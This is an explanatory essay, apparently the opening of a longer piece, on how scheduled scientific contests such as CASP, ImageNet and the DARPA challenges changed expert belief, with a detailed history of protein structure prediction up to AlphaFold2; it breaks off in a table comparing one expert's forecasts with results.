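# How scheduled scientific contests changed what experts believed, and what follows for evaluating frontier AI

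## What a scheduled contest is and how a change of expert opinion can be measured

A scheduled scientific contest is a public test in which competing teams apply their methods to the same task, under rules and on a date that the organisers fix in advance. Biologists hold such contests for programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Computer scientists have held them for programs that transcribe speech, label photographs or predict how a customer will rate a film, and the US military has held them for driverless cars. Most of these contests are held repeatedly, and each occurrence is called a round.

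Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, trace the idea of a scientific contest to June 1696, when the mathematician Johann Bernoulli published a problem he had already solved and invited others to try it: along what curve does a bead slide fastest from one point to another? Five solutions came in, one of them anonymous and probably Newton's, and all were correct. Jakob Bernoulli's entry mattered most later because his technique led towards a new branch of mathematics, but scoring the entries for correctness would not have distinguished it from the others.

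Four modern contests have a reputation for changing what specialists thought possible: CASP in protein structure prediction, the DARPA Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles, the ImageNet challenge in image recognition and the Netflix Prize for film recommendations. That reputation is hard to check because it concerns expert consensus, meaning what most active researchers in a field believe is true or achievable, and nobody kept a running record of that. Checking it requires knowing what researchers believed before a result, how soon they changed their minds and roughly how large a change the result justified.

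Contests at least make it possible to ask whether expert opinion changed, because they produce a numerical result on a known date, and scientific evaluation otherwise has few dates. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) calls the usual process "organic" evaluation. Three to five reviewers approve a paper, and then the field decides over months or years whether to build on it, weighing values such as novelty, cost and robustness. In "formal" evaluation, a central body reduces these values to one or two that anyone can read immediately, which gives a clear answer to a much narrower question.

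### The parts of a contest

David Donoho's 2017 essay *50 Years of Data Science* gives the standard definition of the common task framework, the research format behind most computing contests. It has three ingredients: a public set of training data, enrolled competitors who all try to infer a prediction rule from those data, and a referee. The referee runs each submitted rule on test data that no competitor has seen and reports the score automatically. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) include a public leaderboard, which ranks entries by score, among the components of a modern benchmark. Stolovitzky and colleagues add a time limit, which gets people working on the problem at the same time.

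A scheduled contest has a common task, a fixed date, hidden answers, neutral scoring and a published ranking. The date matters because a team that chooses when to announce its results will do so when they are good. With a deadline, every team is scored on what it has at the time, and failures are recorded too. The ranking shows how far the winner finished ahead of the runner-up, so a reader can tell whether one group made a large advance or the whole field improved gradually.

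A contest can hide the answers from entrants in two ways. In a blind test, entrants submit before they know the answers, and often nobody knows them yet. A held-out test set is a weaker safeguard, because the answers already exist and the organisers withhold them. Much of machine learning has used neither. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that statistics prescribed locking the test set away, but practitioners put theirs on the internet. *Academic competitions* (2023) lists a feature-selection challenge from 2003 as one of the oldest machine learning competitions in which the organisers withheld the test data.

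Without a referee, results can be biased even when researchers are honest. Researchers who choose their own data and their own measure will tend to favour their own method, even unconsciously, which Stolovitzky and colleagues call the "self-assessment trap". Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, show how much choosing which results to report can matter. They trained a small neural network to fit a simple noisy curve over one stretch of values, then tested it over a wider stretch, and repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. The runs looked similar on the training data, but on the wider stretch the error ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A researcher who reported only the best run could state its error accurately and still give a figure less than half the average.

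### Where the format came from

The framework grew out of a funding crisis in speech and language research, which the linguist Mark Liberman describes in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary from 2010. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter about speech recognition that was ruder and, in Liberman's judgment, even more damaging. Pierce wrote that researchers in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He called their work "an experience, not an experiment", because they built elaborate systems that did little or failed for reasons nobody could make out, and nobody learned anything definite.

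Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, met this complaint by having his speech group compare algorithms on stable training and test sets, with measures that a computer calculated. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and extended the idea from comparing algorithms to comparing rival research groups. (The abstract of a talk at the 2011 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) gives the starting year as 1987 and describes the original aim as insurance "against fraud".) The routine was in place by the summer of 1988. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* set out the recordings and scoring rules for that June's DARPA tests. Pallett worked for the National Bureau of Standards, a government body with no speech recogniser of its own to promote.

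The format addressed Pierce's doubt about evidence, because a sceptical funder could see whether this year's systems beat last year's and no longer had to trust a demonstration staged by its makers. It took decades of small gains to answer his other doubt, that engineering was a waste of money until the underlying science was sound. Donoho, summarising Liberman, reports that error rates under the framework typically fall by a fixed percentage a year until they level off, and that a one-point improvement could be cause for celebration. Because this progress is gradual, a change in expert opinion can't be tied to a single day.

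Liberman writes that many researchers at first complained that frequent scoring made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Researchers later took the method for granted and used it even when no funder required it.

This history should be read with some caution because most of it comes from Liberman, who worked in the field and admired Jelinek. Donoho says that he follows Liberman's account. Pierce's letter and Pallett's test rules were written at the time, but the claim that DARPA mainly wanted to persuade sceptics is a later interpretation, and Liberman says only that this "seems" to have been the motive.

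### The four contests

| | CASP | DARPA Grand Challenges | ImageNet challenge | Netflix Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1994 onwards | 2004, 2005, 2007 | 2010 to 2017 | 2006 to 2009 |
| Task | Predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids | Drive a course with nobody at the wheel: desert in 2004 and 2005, mock city streets in 2007 | Main task: name the object in a photograph, from 1,000 categories | Predict the star ratings that customers gave to films |
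| Measure of success | Closeness to the structure found by experiment, often on a scale of 0 to 100 | Finishing within the time limit, fastest first; traffic rules also counted in 2007 | Share of photographs for which all five of a program's guesses are wrong | Prediction error at least 10% below that of Netflix's own system |
| Prize | No cash prize | $1 million in 2004, $2 million in 2005, $2 million for first place in 2007 | No large cash prize | $1 million, with yearly progress prizes of $50,000 |
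| Who scored | Independent assessors, helped by automatic measures | DARPA officials | The organisers, using labels they had held back | Netflix, using ratings it had held back |
| Did it recur? | Every two years | Three events, with new courses and changing rules | Every year | No |

These four contests provide different kinds of evidence. ImageNet comes closest to a repeated measurement on one scale. CASP also repeats, but it uses new proteins in every round, and some sets are harder than others. The Grand Challenges used a different course each time and, in 2007, a different problem. The Netflix Prize was one long contest, and its progress prizes rewarded the best score so far rather than the results of separate rounds. Kutz and colleagues call the Netflix Prize "perhaps the earliest" common task framework, but that cannot be right, because DARPA was running speech tests on the same principle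 about twenty years earlier.

### Signs of what experts believe

Belief leaves traces, and three of them are usable: recorded forecasts, public statements and the adoption of methods.

A recorded forecast is a dated prediction made before the result was known. It is the clearest of these signs because nobody can revise it afterwards, but it is also the rarest, and the people who answer forecasting questions may not resemble their colleagues. A single forecast shows only how much the result surprised the forecaster. Measuring a change of belief requires asking similar people the same question again after the result, which happens less often. Even then, a forecast of a score may reveal little about what the forecaster would take that score to mean.

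Public statements are more plentiful, and Pierce's letter is a good example because it is signed, dated and blunt. He wrote that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. We can't tell from the letter how many people agreed with him in 1969, and the "unless" makes it hard to say which later machine would have proved him wrong. Public statements can also reflect the speaker's interests, since someone asking for a grant has reason to sound hopeful and someone defending a rival programme has reason to sound doubtful.

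Adoption, the share of researchers or entries using a method, can be counted, but people adopt methods for reasons other than belief. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". A researcher in that position may switch to the winning method while thinking it a dead end. Taking part in a contest is no better as evidence that researchers trust the contest. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks, Practical issues* (2024) describes CASP as its field's de facto forum, where entering is "as much an incentive as a mandate".

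The same difficulty arises when researchers drop a method or a problem. According to Liberman, most American speech researchers outside IBM responded to Pierce's letter by leaving the field or retreating to very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary. They could have come to agree with Pierce, but they could equally have lost their funding.

These signs fail for different reasons, so a shift in all of them is much better evidence than a shift in one. If entrants switch methods within a year while forecasts barely move, the switch is more likely due to incentives than to a change of opinion.

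### Why memories are poor evidence

A fourth source, the easiest to find and the least reliable, is what experts say after a success about what they used to think. In *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Google Research's page of tributes, the language researcher Bob Moore describes first hearing Jelinek speak at a workshop in 1984. Moore recalls being sure that the statistical approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often, at DARPA's technology meetings among other places, and he and much of his field gradually changed their minds.

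The timing of Moore's account is consistent with DARPA's evaluations having changed minds, but he was writing some 26 years after the workshop, about a man who had just died and whose ideas had won. People who know an outcome tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Moore instead remembers doubt, which counts somewhat in his account's favour. However, someone writing a tribute may exaggerate past doubt to make the achievement seem greater, and a reader cannot tell which of these errors affected the account. Moore also gives no date for the change, only "gradually", and colleagues who never changed their minds are unlikely to contribute to such a page. Recollections like this are useful mainly for working out which documents from the 1980s to look for.

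### How far a result should move a belief

To call a change of opinion too large or too small, one needs a yardstick. Bayes' rule provides one. In the form that uses odds, it reads:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the method works ÷ chance of the result if it does not)

Suppose an expert gives a new method a 10% chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a working method passes a blind test 80% of the time while a worthless one passes by luck 4% of the time. A pass is then 20 times more likely if the method works. After a pass, the odds become 20 to 9, so the expert should now give the method a 20/29 chance of working, or about 69%.

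Now suppose the inventors test the method themselves 17 times and publish the best attempt. If the attempts are independent, a working method is almost certain to pass at least once. A worthless one fails all 17 with probability 0.96 to the power of 17, or about 50%, so it also passes at least once about half the time. A published pass is therefore only about twice as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. An expert who reads about this pass moves from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2 to 9, which is a belief of 2/11, or about 18%, even though the test is the same one the other expert read about.

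Contests are also vulnerable to luck. If 17 worthless methods enter a blind contest, there is again an even chance that at least one of them passes, and Stolovitzky and colleagues warn that hundreds of entries weaken the statistical case for any one of them. But everyone can count the entrants in a contest, whereas nobody outside a laboratory can count its unpublished attempts. If the same method passes a second, independent blind test, the 69% rises to about 98%.

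An expert's final belief also depends on their starting belief. A colleague who began at 1% should be at about 17% after the first round, and can reasonably remain a sceptic. Disagreement after a striking result therefore does not prove that anyone has ignored it.

A distortion, by this standard, is a change of belief that is larger or smaller than the result supports, or a change in a belief that the result does not bear on. The last kind, in which an expert may change the wrong belief by the right amount, is probably the easiest to miss. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a score alone supports only an estimate of how the method would do on new examples of the same kind, provided that the test data are independent of the method, come from the same source as the new examples and are numerous enough. Broader claims, such as progress on recognising images in general, need further assumptions,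 which need their own evidence. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that researchers skipped this step. They write that DARPA's format suited narrow, practical tasks like transcription, and that people later stretched it to cover claims about "general" vision or language ability.

### Selection and the missing comparison

Two problems limit what anyone can learn from the four contests. The first is that people know about them because success followed. Donoho writes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically. Even if he is right about the share of successes that had contests, we still need to know what share of contests led to success. If ten successful fields all held contests and so did 200 fields that got nowhere, his sentence would still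 be true, but a new contest would have about a one in twenty chance of success. Estimates of how fast contests change minds are therefore likely to be too high if they rest on the famous cases. Researchers can partly correct for this by studying contests that moved opinion little, or that moved it towards pessimism, as when every model in sociology's Fragile Families Challenge predicted young people's lives poorly.

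The other problem can't be solved that way, because nobody can observe the same field without its contest. Interactive AI Magazine's summary of a later history by Liberman and Wayne credits DARPA's language breakthroughs to the common task method, but also to strong multiyear funding, larger collections of data and rapidly growing computer power. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning, the family of methods behind most current AI, took over because it gained so much from data and computing. If so, experts might have accepted it without a contest, perhaps a few years later. Neighbouring fields without contests make an imperfect comparison, since they also differ in funding, data and difficulty. The dates when researchers changed their views are better evidence. Where they changed their stated views within weeks of a result and gave that result as their reason, the contest very probably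 determined when they did so, but we can't tell from the dates whether they would have reached the same view anyway.

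## Blind prediction of protein structures: CASP from 1994 to 2018

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, or structure. The structure largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, or sequence, quickly and cheaply, but finding the structure requires laboratory work that can take years and sometimes fails. *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012) reported about a thousand times as many known sequences as known structures, and the gap was growing.

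In principle, a computer should be able to work out a protein's shape from its sequence. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) traces this idea to Christian Anfinsen, who concluded from experiments on one protein that its stable shape depends only on its sequence and the solution around it. But a chain can take up far too many shapes for a program to try them all. Most successful programs have therefore relied on evolutionary relationships between proteins. Related proteins have similar shapes, so a program can use the known structure of a relative as a template. Predicting a structure without a template, which specialists call free modelling, is much harder.

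### How a round works

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, depends on structures that laboratories are about to determine or have not yet published. John Moult of the University of Maryland led the team that organised the first round in 1994. In a notice titled *Blindfold predictions*, he asked researchers who determine structures by experiment for the sequences of proteins whose structures were nearly finished. A trial request to 12 laboratories had produced six candidates, and he hoped for about ten in each of three categories. He received 33 proteins, known as targets, and 35 groups submitted more than 100 predictions, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, which runs the contest.

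The procedure has changed little since. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), describes the thirteenth round, CASP13, held in 2018. The organisers collected sequences from experimenters and released them to entrants. Automatic programs had 72 hours to return a structure, and teams that wanted to use slower methods or their own judgment had three weeks. Independent assessors then compared the entries with the experimental structures without knowing who had submitted them. Participants met in December to discuss the results, and the journal *Proteins* published the assessors' reports alongside papers by some of the more successful teams. Ninety-eight research groups tested 185 methods and submitted over 57,000 predictions of various kinds.

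Assessors cannot compete. In 2000, for example, Manfred Sippl's team, one of the strongest in the first three rounds, could not enter because it was judging one of the categories.

The organisers have less control over the targets, which depend on what experimenters are working on. High scores on a set of easy proteins could be mistaken for progress, so the organisers rank each target by how closely its sequence and structure resemble those of proteins already in the public database, and compare scores only between targets of similar difficulty. The ranking leaves out how many related sequences biologists have collected for each target, which later turned out to matter a great deal.

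### The score

Since the third round, the main score has been GDT_TS, which stands for "global distance test, total score". Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and counts the residues whose central carbon atom falls within 1 ångström of its true position, then within 2, 4 and 8. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of a small atom.) For each distance, the program tries many ways of laying one structure over the other and keeps the one that fits the most residues. The score is the average of the four percentages:

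GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

Here are three predictions for an invented protein of 20 residues.

| Prediction | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å | GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of many sizes | 5 residues (25%) | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) | 57.5 |
| Every residue 3 Å off | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 20 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 50 |
| Half nearly exact, half far off | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) | 50 |

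The last two predictions have the same score, although one is moderately wrong everywhere and the other is excellent for half the protein and useless for the rest. A chemist designing a drug to fit the accurate half would much prefer the last one. GDT_TS measures reasonably well whether a program predicted the overall shape correctly, but it is a poor guide to whether a biologist can use the result.

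As a rule of thumb, a random structure scores between 20 and 30, and a score above about 50 means the chain follows roughly the right path. Above about 75, many of the finer details are right too. Kryshtafovych, Venclovas and colleagues (2005), in *Progress Over the First Decade of CASP Experiments*, wrote that the task would be complete when almost all models scored above 90, however difficult the target. They chose 90 rather than 100 because the experimental structures also contain errors.

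### The first round and the claims before it

In the early 1990s researchers reported what looked like rapid and sometimes decisive progress, but the methods disappointed people who tried to use them. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting. This need not involve fraud. David Baker of the University of Washington, whose group wrote the prediction program Rosetta, told the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) that it is all too easy to produce a program that gets a structure right if you know the structure in advance.

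In the 1994 round, blind predictions for proteins without a usable template were essentially random, according to Lupas and colleagues. Predictions were better when the structure of a related protein was known, but it was still hard to improve on a plain copy of the nearest template, and attempts to refine the copy with physical calculations seemed to make it worse. The organisers wrote that "plenty went wrong" and that this was the main value of the exercise.

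The round had only 33 targets in three categories, too few to show that any particular earlier paper was wrong. But it was strong evidence against the papers' claims as a group, because near-random results across the hardest class would have been very unlikely if several of the published methods had worked as described.

Two years later the results were somewhat better, and the *New York Times* headline was "Proteins 1, Computer 0". One of the organisers told the paper that progress was "encouraging but still a very long way from anything that could be useful". An assessor concluded that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Both statements are modest and fit the scores well. They are among the few recorded opinions from the period by people who had just seen the blind results.

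### The flat years, and what experts wrote during them

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found in 2005 that the best scores for targets of middling difficulty had doubled over the first decade, from about 30 in the first round to about 60 in the sixth, in 2004. They said they could not tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from the growth of the sequence and structure databases.

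Progress on the hardest targets was less clear, even at the time. After the fourth round, in 2000, two of the three principal assessors said there had been progress since the earlier rounds. The third, who judged predictions based on closely related proteins, was less certain. In 2004, visual inspection suggested that models of new shapes had improved, but the numerical measures showed almost no change from 2002.

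The scores then stalled, from 2002 to 2016 according to Lupas and colleagues. Mohammed AlQuraishi worked on prediction methods and entered CASP13. In his December 2018 blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, he considered only the hardest class and described the ten years before 2012 as basically flat. Dill and MacCallum wrote in 2012 that progress had slowed since 2004 but had continued in small steps. By all three accounts, an expert who followed the headline scores would have seen little movement for about ten years.

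What experts published in those years was mostly optimistic. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2005 that "another decade of this level of progress would result in excellent models", which is close to a forecast, but conditional on progress continuing at the same rate. Scores for targets of medium difficulty had risen about 30 points in ten years, so another 30 would have brought them to about 90 by 2014. But according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center, the accuracy of template-based models improved less between 2004 and 2014 than in the following two years.

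Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2007) wrote in the review *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* that structure prediction "has now become quite good", and gave CASP some of the credit. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) introduced the results of the 2006 round in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*. They pointed to models that improved on the best single template and to automatic programs that were catching up with human teams. In August 2008 *Science* ran an article on protein folding titled "Problem Solved* (*sort of)". The UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Predicting protein shape* lists the article, with Dill and another of the school's scientists as commentators.

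In their 2008 review, Dill and colleagues mostly measured progress from a distant starting point. They wrote that the successes were far beyond what anyone had expected thirty years earlier, when prediction had seemed impossible. That was true, and would have been true even if there had been almost no progress since 2002. Their chart of CASP results happened to stop at the 2002 round, although two more had taken place by then, so it showed only the years when the curves were rising. They did list things programs still could not do, such as predict the structures of large proteins and proteins that sit in cell membranes, or routinely keep errors below 3 Å. They also had only two rounds after 2002 to go on, which is not much evidence of a long stall.

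By 2012 the tone had changed a little. Dill and MacCallum estimated that for about 10% of targets the best predictions were good enough to guide laboratory work or start a search for a drug, using a GDT_TS of 85 as the cutoff. Predicting the other 90% that well "remains a challenge", they wrote. They thought it was no longer useful to ask whether the folding problem was solved.

The evidence of real pessimism comes mainly from later accounts. Lupas and colleagues recalled in 2021 that the standstill had led some in the field to wonder whether a solution would ever come. Crow's magazine article *Go with the fold* reports that the community was on the brink of abandoning the contest until the 2014 round, when Baker's group began to get its predictions almost right. That may well be true, since people rarely publish their doubts about whether to hold the next meeting. But entries had not collapsed.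 More than 200 groups took part in 2004, and 95 human teams and 122 automatic programs took part in 2012. So if the organisers did consider stopping, it was probably because they had little new to report.

The flat scores seem to have had surprisingly little effect on published opinion. This may be partly because reviewers have some reason to sound hopeful about their own field. Researchers may also have rightly paid attention to developments that the headline score did not measure, such as better automatic programs.

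### How the stall ended

The method that ended the stall uses evolution differently, to infer which residues touch in the folded protein. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often has to be matched by a mutation in the other or the protein stops working. Researchers can therefore line up the sequences of many related proteins and look for positions that change together. With enough inferred contacts, a program can work out the fold, much as one could reconstruct a map from a list of which towns are neighbours.

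Since the 1990s, researchers had tried to infer which residues touch from which ones change together across related sequences, with poor results. If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. The early methods looked at one pair at a time, so they could not separate these indirect links from direct ones. From around 2010, several groups published statistical methods that separated the two by considering all the pairs at once. These methods needed at least several hundred related sequences.

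According to *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction in CASP10*, the newest methods did not take part in the 2012 round of CASP, probably because none of its 114 targets had enough known relatives. The organisers wanted hard targets, and a protein with few known relatives is hard to predict. As a result, the field's most promising new idea went untested in its main contest.

By Bayes' rule, the flat CASP scores in 2012 were no evidence against methods that had not been entered, because the scores would have been flat whether or not those methods worked. The scores were good evidence that the older methods had reached a limit. Experts were therefore justified in being pessimistic about the older methods but not about the problem itself, and they could have learned this from journals about four years before CASP showed it. In November 2012, Dill and MacCallum named the new contact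 methods among several developments that "promise to further improve prediction accuracy".

CASP's assessors score contact predictions by taking a program's most confident ones, one for every five residues in the chain, and counting how many are right. For a protein of 100 residues, that means 20 contacts, and for years the best groups got about four right. The best average rose to 27% in 2014 and 47% in 2016, or about five and then nine contacts in 20, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center. The 2014 round also produced the first accurate model of a large protein with a new shape, 256 residues long, but most of the hard targets that year still had too few relatives for the method to help.

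The 2016 gain was broad as well as large. Twenty-six methods predicted contacts better than the best method of 2014. This is about as clear a case of adoption as CASP offers, and it took one round. Teams surely acted partly out of a wish to place well, but that incentive favored techniques that worked, because a team that copied a useless one would not have beaten the previous winner.

It is harder to judge whether the flat years discouraged new approaches. AlQuraishi writes that the usual recipe of predicting contacts and then feeding them into a complicated folding program had become so entrenched that most researchers could not see the second step as unnecessary. He says much of the resistance to his own method, which trained a single system to predict structure from sequence, arose because it omitted that step. But he is describing the reception of his own work, and his program did badly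 in 2018, so the sceptics had some grounds for doubt. As early as 2000, teams seeking the best result had also begun to converge on similar combinations of techniques. Academic groups still developed the new contact methods during the flat years, even though scores were not improving. The contest may have narrowed the range of methods people entered more than the range they tried.

### CASP13 and the arrival of AlphaFold

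DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018 with a team of about ten people. Its program, AlphaFold, came first overall.

AlphaFold started from the same evolutionary information as its rivals. Most groups had used it to predict whether two residues touch. AlphaFold's neural network instead estimated, for every pair of residues, the probability of each of a range of distances. The program turned these estimates into a smooth function whose value was lowest for the most plausible structures, then adjusted a starting structure to reduce that value until it could get no lower. The team had begun with more conventional and complicated folding methods and found halfway through the contest that this simpler one worked as well. Jinbo Xu, an academic competitor, had independently come up with predicting distances and described his version publicly a few weeks before the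 results, but he used only the most likely distance for each pair.

On the free modelling targets, the best model submitted for each target scored 65.7 on average in 2018, up from 52.9 in 2016, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center. In their report on the round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked whether the targets had been easier and found that their average difficulty was almost the same as in the previous two rounds. They also found that several groups had improved a lot. The best precision for predicted contacts rose from 47% to 70%, and more than one group came close to 70%. AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets, though its lead was larger on the hard ones. Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational".

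AlQuraishi compared AlphaFold's advance with the field's usual rate of progress. He took the average gain per round on the hardest targets between 2012 and 2016, projected it to 2018, and compared the result with the scores of the two leading groups. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, had improved by almost exactly the projected amount. AlphaFold had improved by about 1.8 times as much, which he rounded to "two CASPs in one". By this measure, the field's usual progress accounted for more than half of AlphaFold's gain over the previous best.

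The estimate depends heavily on the baseline, and he told his readers to treat it with great caution. He used the years from 2012 to 2016, when progress was unusually fast. If he had also included the flat decade, the expected gain would have been much smaller, and the same result would have looked like many rounds of progress. There were also only 31 free modelling targets. Still, his baseline suited his question better, because AlphaFold built on the methods behind the recent gains.

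AlQuraishi also gave a forecast, which makes his post an unusually valuable record of expert belief. He wrote that if the trend continued, including AlphaFold's contribution, the average score would reach about 85 in perhaps two more rounds, or four years, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could be called solved. But he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. He thought people might have left the meeting "a bit too optimistic", since a team like DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once. DeepMind's next program reached a median score of 92.4 in 2020. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he wrote that he had not expected that level of detail until the end of the decade.

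He judged each question separately. On a stricter version of the score, which halves all the distances, the best programs were still far from a solution. He was unsure whether there had been any detectable progress towards the accuracy needed for drug design, which requires errors of about 1 Å in the part of the protein where the drug binds. He saw no sign of real progress on predicting a structure from a single sequence with no relatives, and thought it could be twenty years away. The result changed his views a good deal on one question and hardly at all on the others, which is how experts should respond to evidence, though they probably do so less often than one might expect.

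The organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, described the same result more boldly, writing that the new methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting the overall fold of single proteins, provided that enough related sequences are known. AlQuraishi said the problem was neither solved nor nearly solved. Most of this disagreement was about what score to require, rather than about the results. The organisers counted a fold as correct at a score above 50, and every free modelling target with enough relatives had passed that mark. AlQuraishi wanted an average of 85 over all the hard targets.

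Press coverage was an even poorer guide. AlQuraishi points out that the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large in absolute terms as the gain between 2016 and 2018, and arguably harder to achieve because it began from a lower level, yet it produced few if any headlines. He was a competitor and admits he arrived at the meeting in low spirits, so he might have been playing the 2018 result down, but the contact figures support him. The best precision rose by 20 points in 2016 and by 23 in 2018. The difference in 2018 was that a famous company with a publicity department had won. Anyone who followed protein science only through the news would have concluded that progress began in 2018, about four years after it did.

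The specialists were shaken even though they had seen the 2016 results. AlQuraishi describes "a broad sense of existential angst" among the academics at the meeting. By his account, many of them first feared that DeepMind had found some brilliant insight, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and then belittled the achievement slightly by attributing it to Alphabet's money. Their opinions seem to have changed most about who would make the next advance and whether a young academic should stay in the field. An outsider's victory is decent evidence about who will make the next advance, but a single victory can't show whether the team won because of its talent, its money or the way it worked.

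### Working in secret between rounds

Part of AlQuraishi's own explanation was that CASP had become the field's accepted test, so groups guarded their discoveries until the results were out and learned from one another only once every two years. In other parts of machine learning, researchers typically shared results every few months. DeepMind's team was small compared with the academic field, but its members could presumably share findings as they worked.

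AlQuraishi's best example concerns the two strongest academic approaches of 2018. Xu's group predicted distances, which carry more information than contacts, but used a rather basic program to fold the protein. Zhang's group used the older contacts but had a much more sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thinks a combination of the two might have rivalled AlphaFold, and that without DeepMind the field would perhaps not have seen it until 2020. Nobody built the combination in time for the contest, so this remains a guess, and he calls part of the argument "highly speculative".

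The secrecy was also far from complete. The statistical contact methods were published years before they greatly improved the scores, and the neural networks that several groups used in 2018 were published in 2017. Groups mostly kept their latest improvements to themselves, and the spread of better contact prediction between 2014 and 2016 suggests that they learned quickly once they had met and compared results. Only an experiment could show whether earlier disclosure would have produced better methods or just removed a reason to work hard on them.

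AlQuraishi wanted researchers to test their methods more often between rounds. A continuous blind test called CAMEO already existed, but he thought its targets were often too easy. He favoured standard sets of training and test proteins, such as ProteinNet, which he had built himself, and argued that most researchers now knew how to keep test data separate from training data. Routine testing would then be held-out rather than blind, which would make the results somewhat less trustworthy. He did not propose giving up CASP, and conceded that DeepMind's results would have been far less convincing outside it.

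## The 2020 protein result and the rounds that followed

DeepMind entered CASP again in 2020 with a rebuilt program, AlphaFold2. In that round, CASP14, it reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4 out of 100. By AlQuraishi's count in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, it produced the best model for 88 of 97 targets, while the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third. The contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, reported that another group scored higher on only four targets. By either count, AlphaFold2 led by far more than was usual in CASP, where the top groups typically had similar results.

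AlphaFold2's lead was widest on the hardest targets, where it usually scored above 80 and got most details right. The second-best models usually scored below 60 on these targets and got little more than the protein chain's overall path right. These figures come from Lupas and colleagues, who helped judge the round.

Rival programs, like the first AlphaFold, reduced the sequences of related proteins to a table showing how strongly each pair of positions changed together, and worked from the table. AlphaFold2 worked from the sequences themselves. It made a rough estimate of the distances between residues, used that estimate to adjust the weight given to each sequence, and repeated both steps many times. DeepMind also trained the whole process as one system, so that errors in the finished structure could be used to correct every earlier step. AlQuraishi's unsuccessful 2018 program had used this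 kind of training with much less evolutionary information. The sceptics of 2018 were right about his program, but Lupas and colleagues consider the training method they doubted an important part of AlphaFold2's success.

### Ruling out easy targets and leaked answers

The assessors saw the scores months before the public did, and some were suspicious. At an online meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said the anonymous group 427 was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow".

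Lupas and colleagues proposed a test using a protein whose structure nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked it. X-rays passing through a protein crystal leave a pattern that lacks some of the information needed to work out the structure. A sufficiently accurate model of the protein can supply the missing part. Lupas's group had held such a pattern for a membrane protein for almost a decade without being able to solve the structure. With Group 427's model, which scored about 80, they solved it readily. The next best models scored about 55 and were too inaccurate to be much use. This was only one protein, but an entrant relying on stolen answers would almost certainly have failed on it.

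AlQuraishi had worried that the targets might have been easy that year, but the organisers measured their difficulty and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. The gap between AlphaFold2 and the other groups is even better evidence that easy targets don't explain the result, because all the groups faced the same proteins. He had also wondered whether many predictions had failed despite the high median, but only five of AlphaFold2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Three of those five were for parts of larger complexes, whose shape depends on neighbours that the program had no information about.

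Experimental error may explain some of the remaining disagreement between AlphaFold2's predictions and the laboratory structures. AlphaFold2 scored above 90 on about two thirds of the targets, roughly the level at which Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect such error to limit the score. For one protein, the best computed structures fitted the laboratory's raw measurements better than the laboratory's own structure did.

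### What one expert had expected

AlQuraishi's two blog posts make it possible to compare the result with an expert's expectations, but he wrote down only some of those expectations in advance.

| What AlQuraishi expected | When he recorded it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An average of about 85 on the hardest targets by about 2022, if the trend continued | In his 2018 post | The best models reached about 85 on the hardest targets in 2020 |
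| A median error of 4 Å by 2022 | Recalled in 2020 | 1.6 Å in 2020 |
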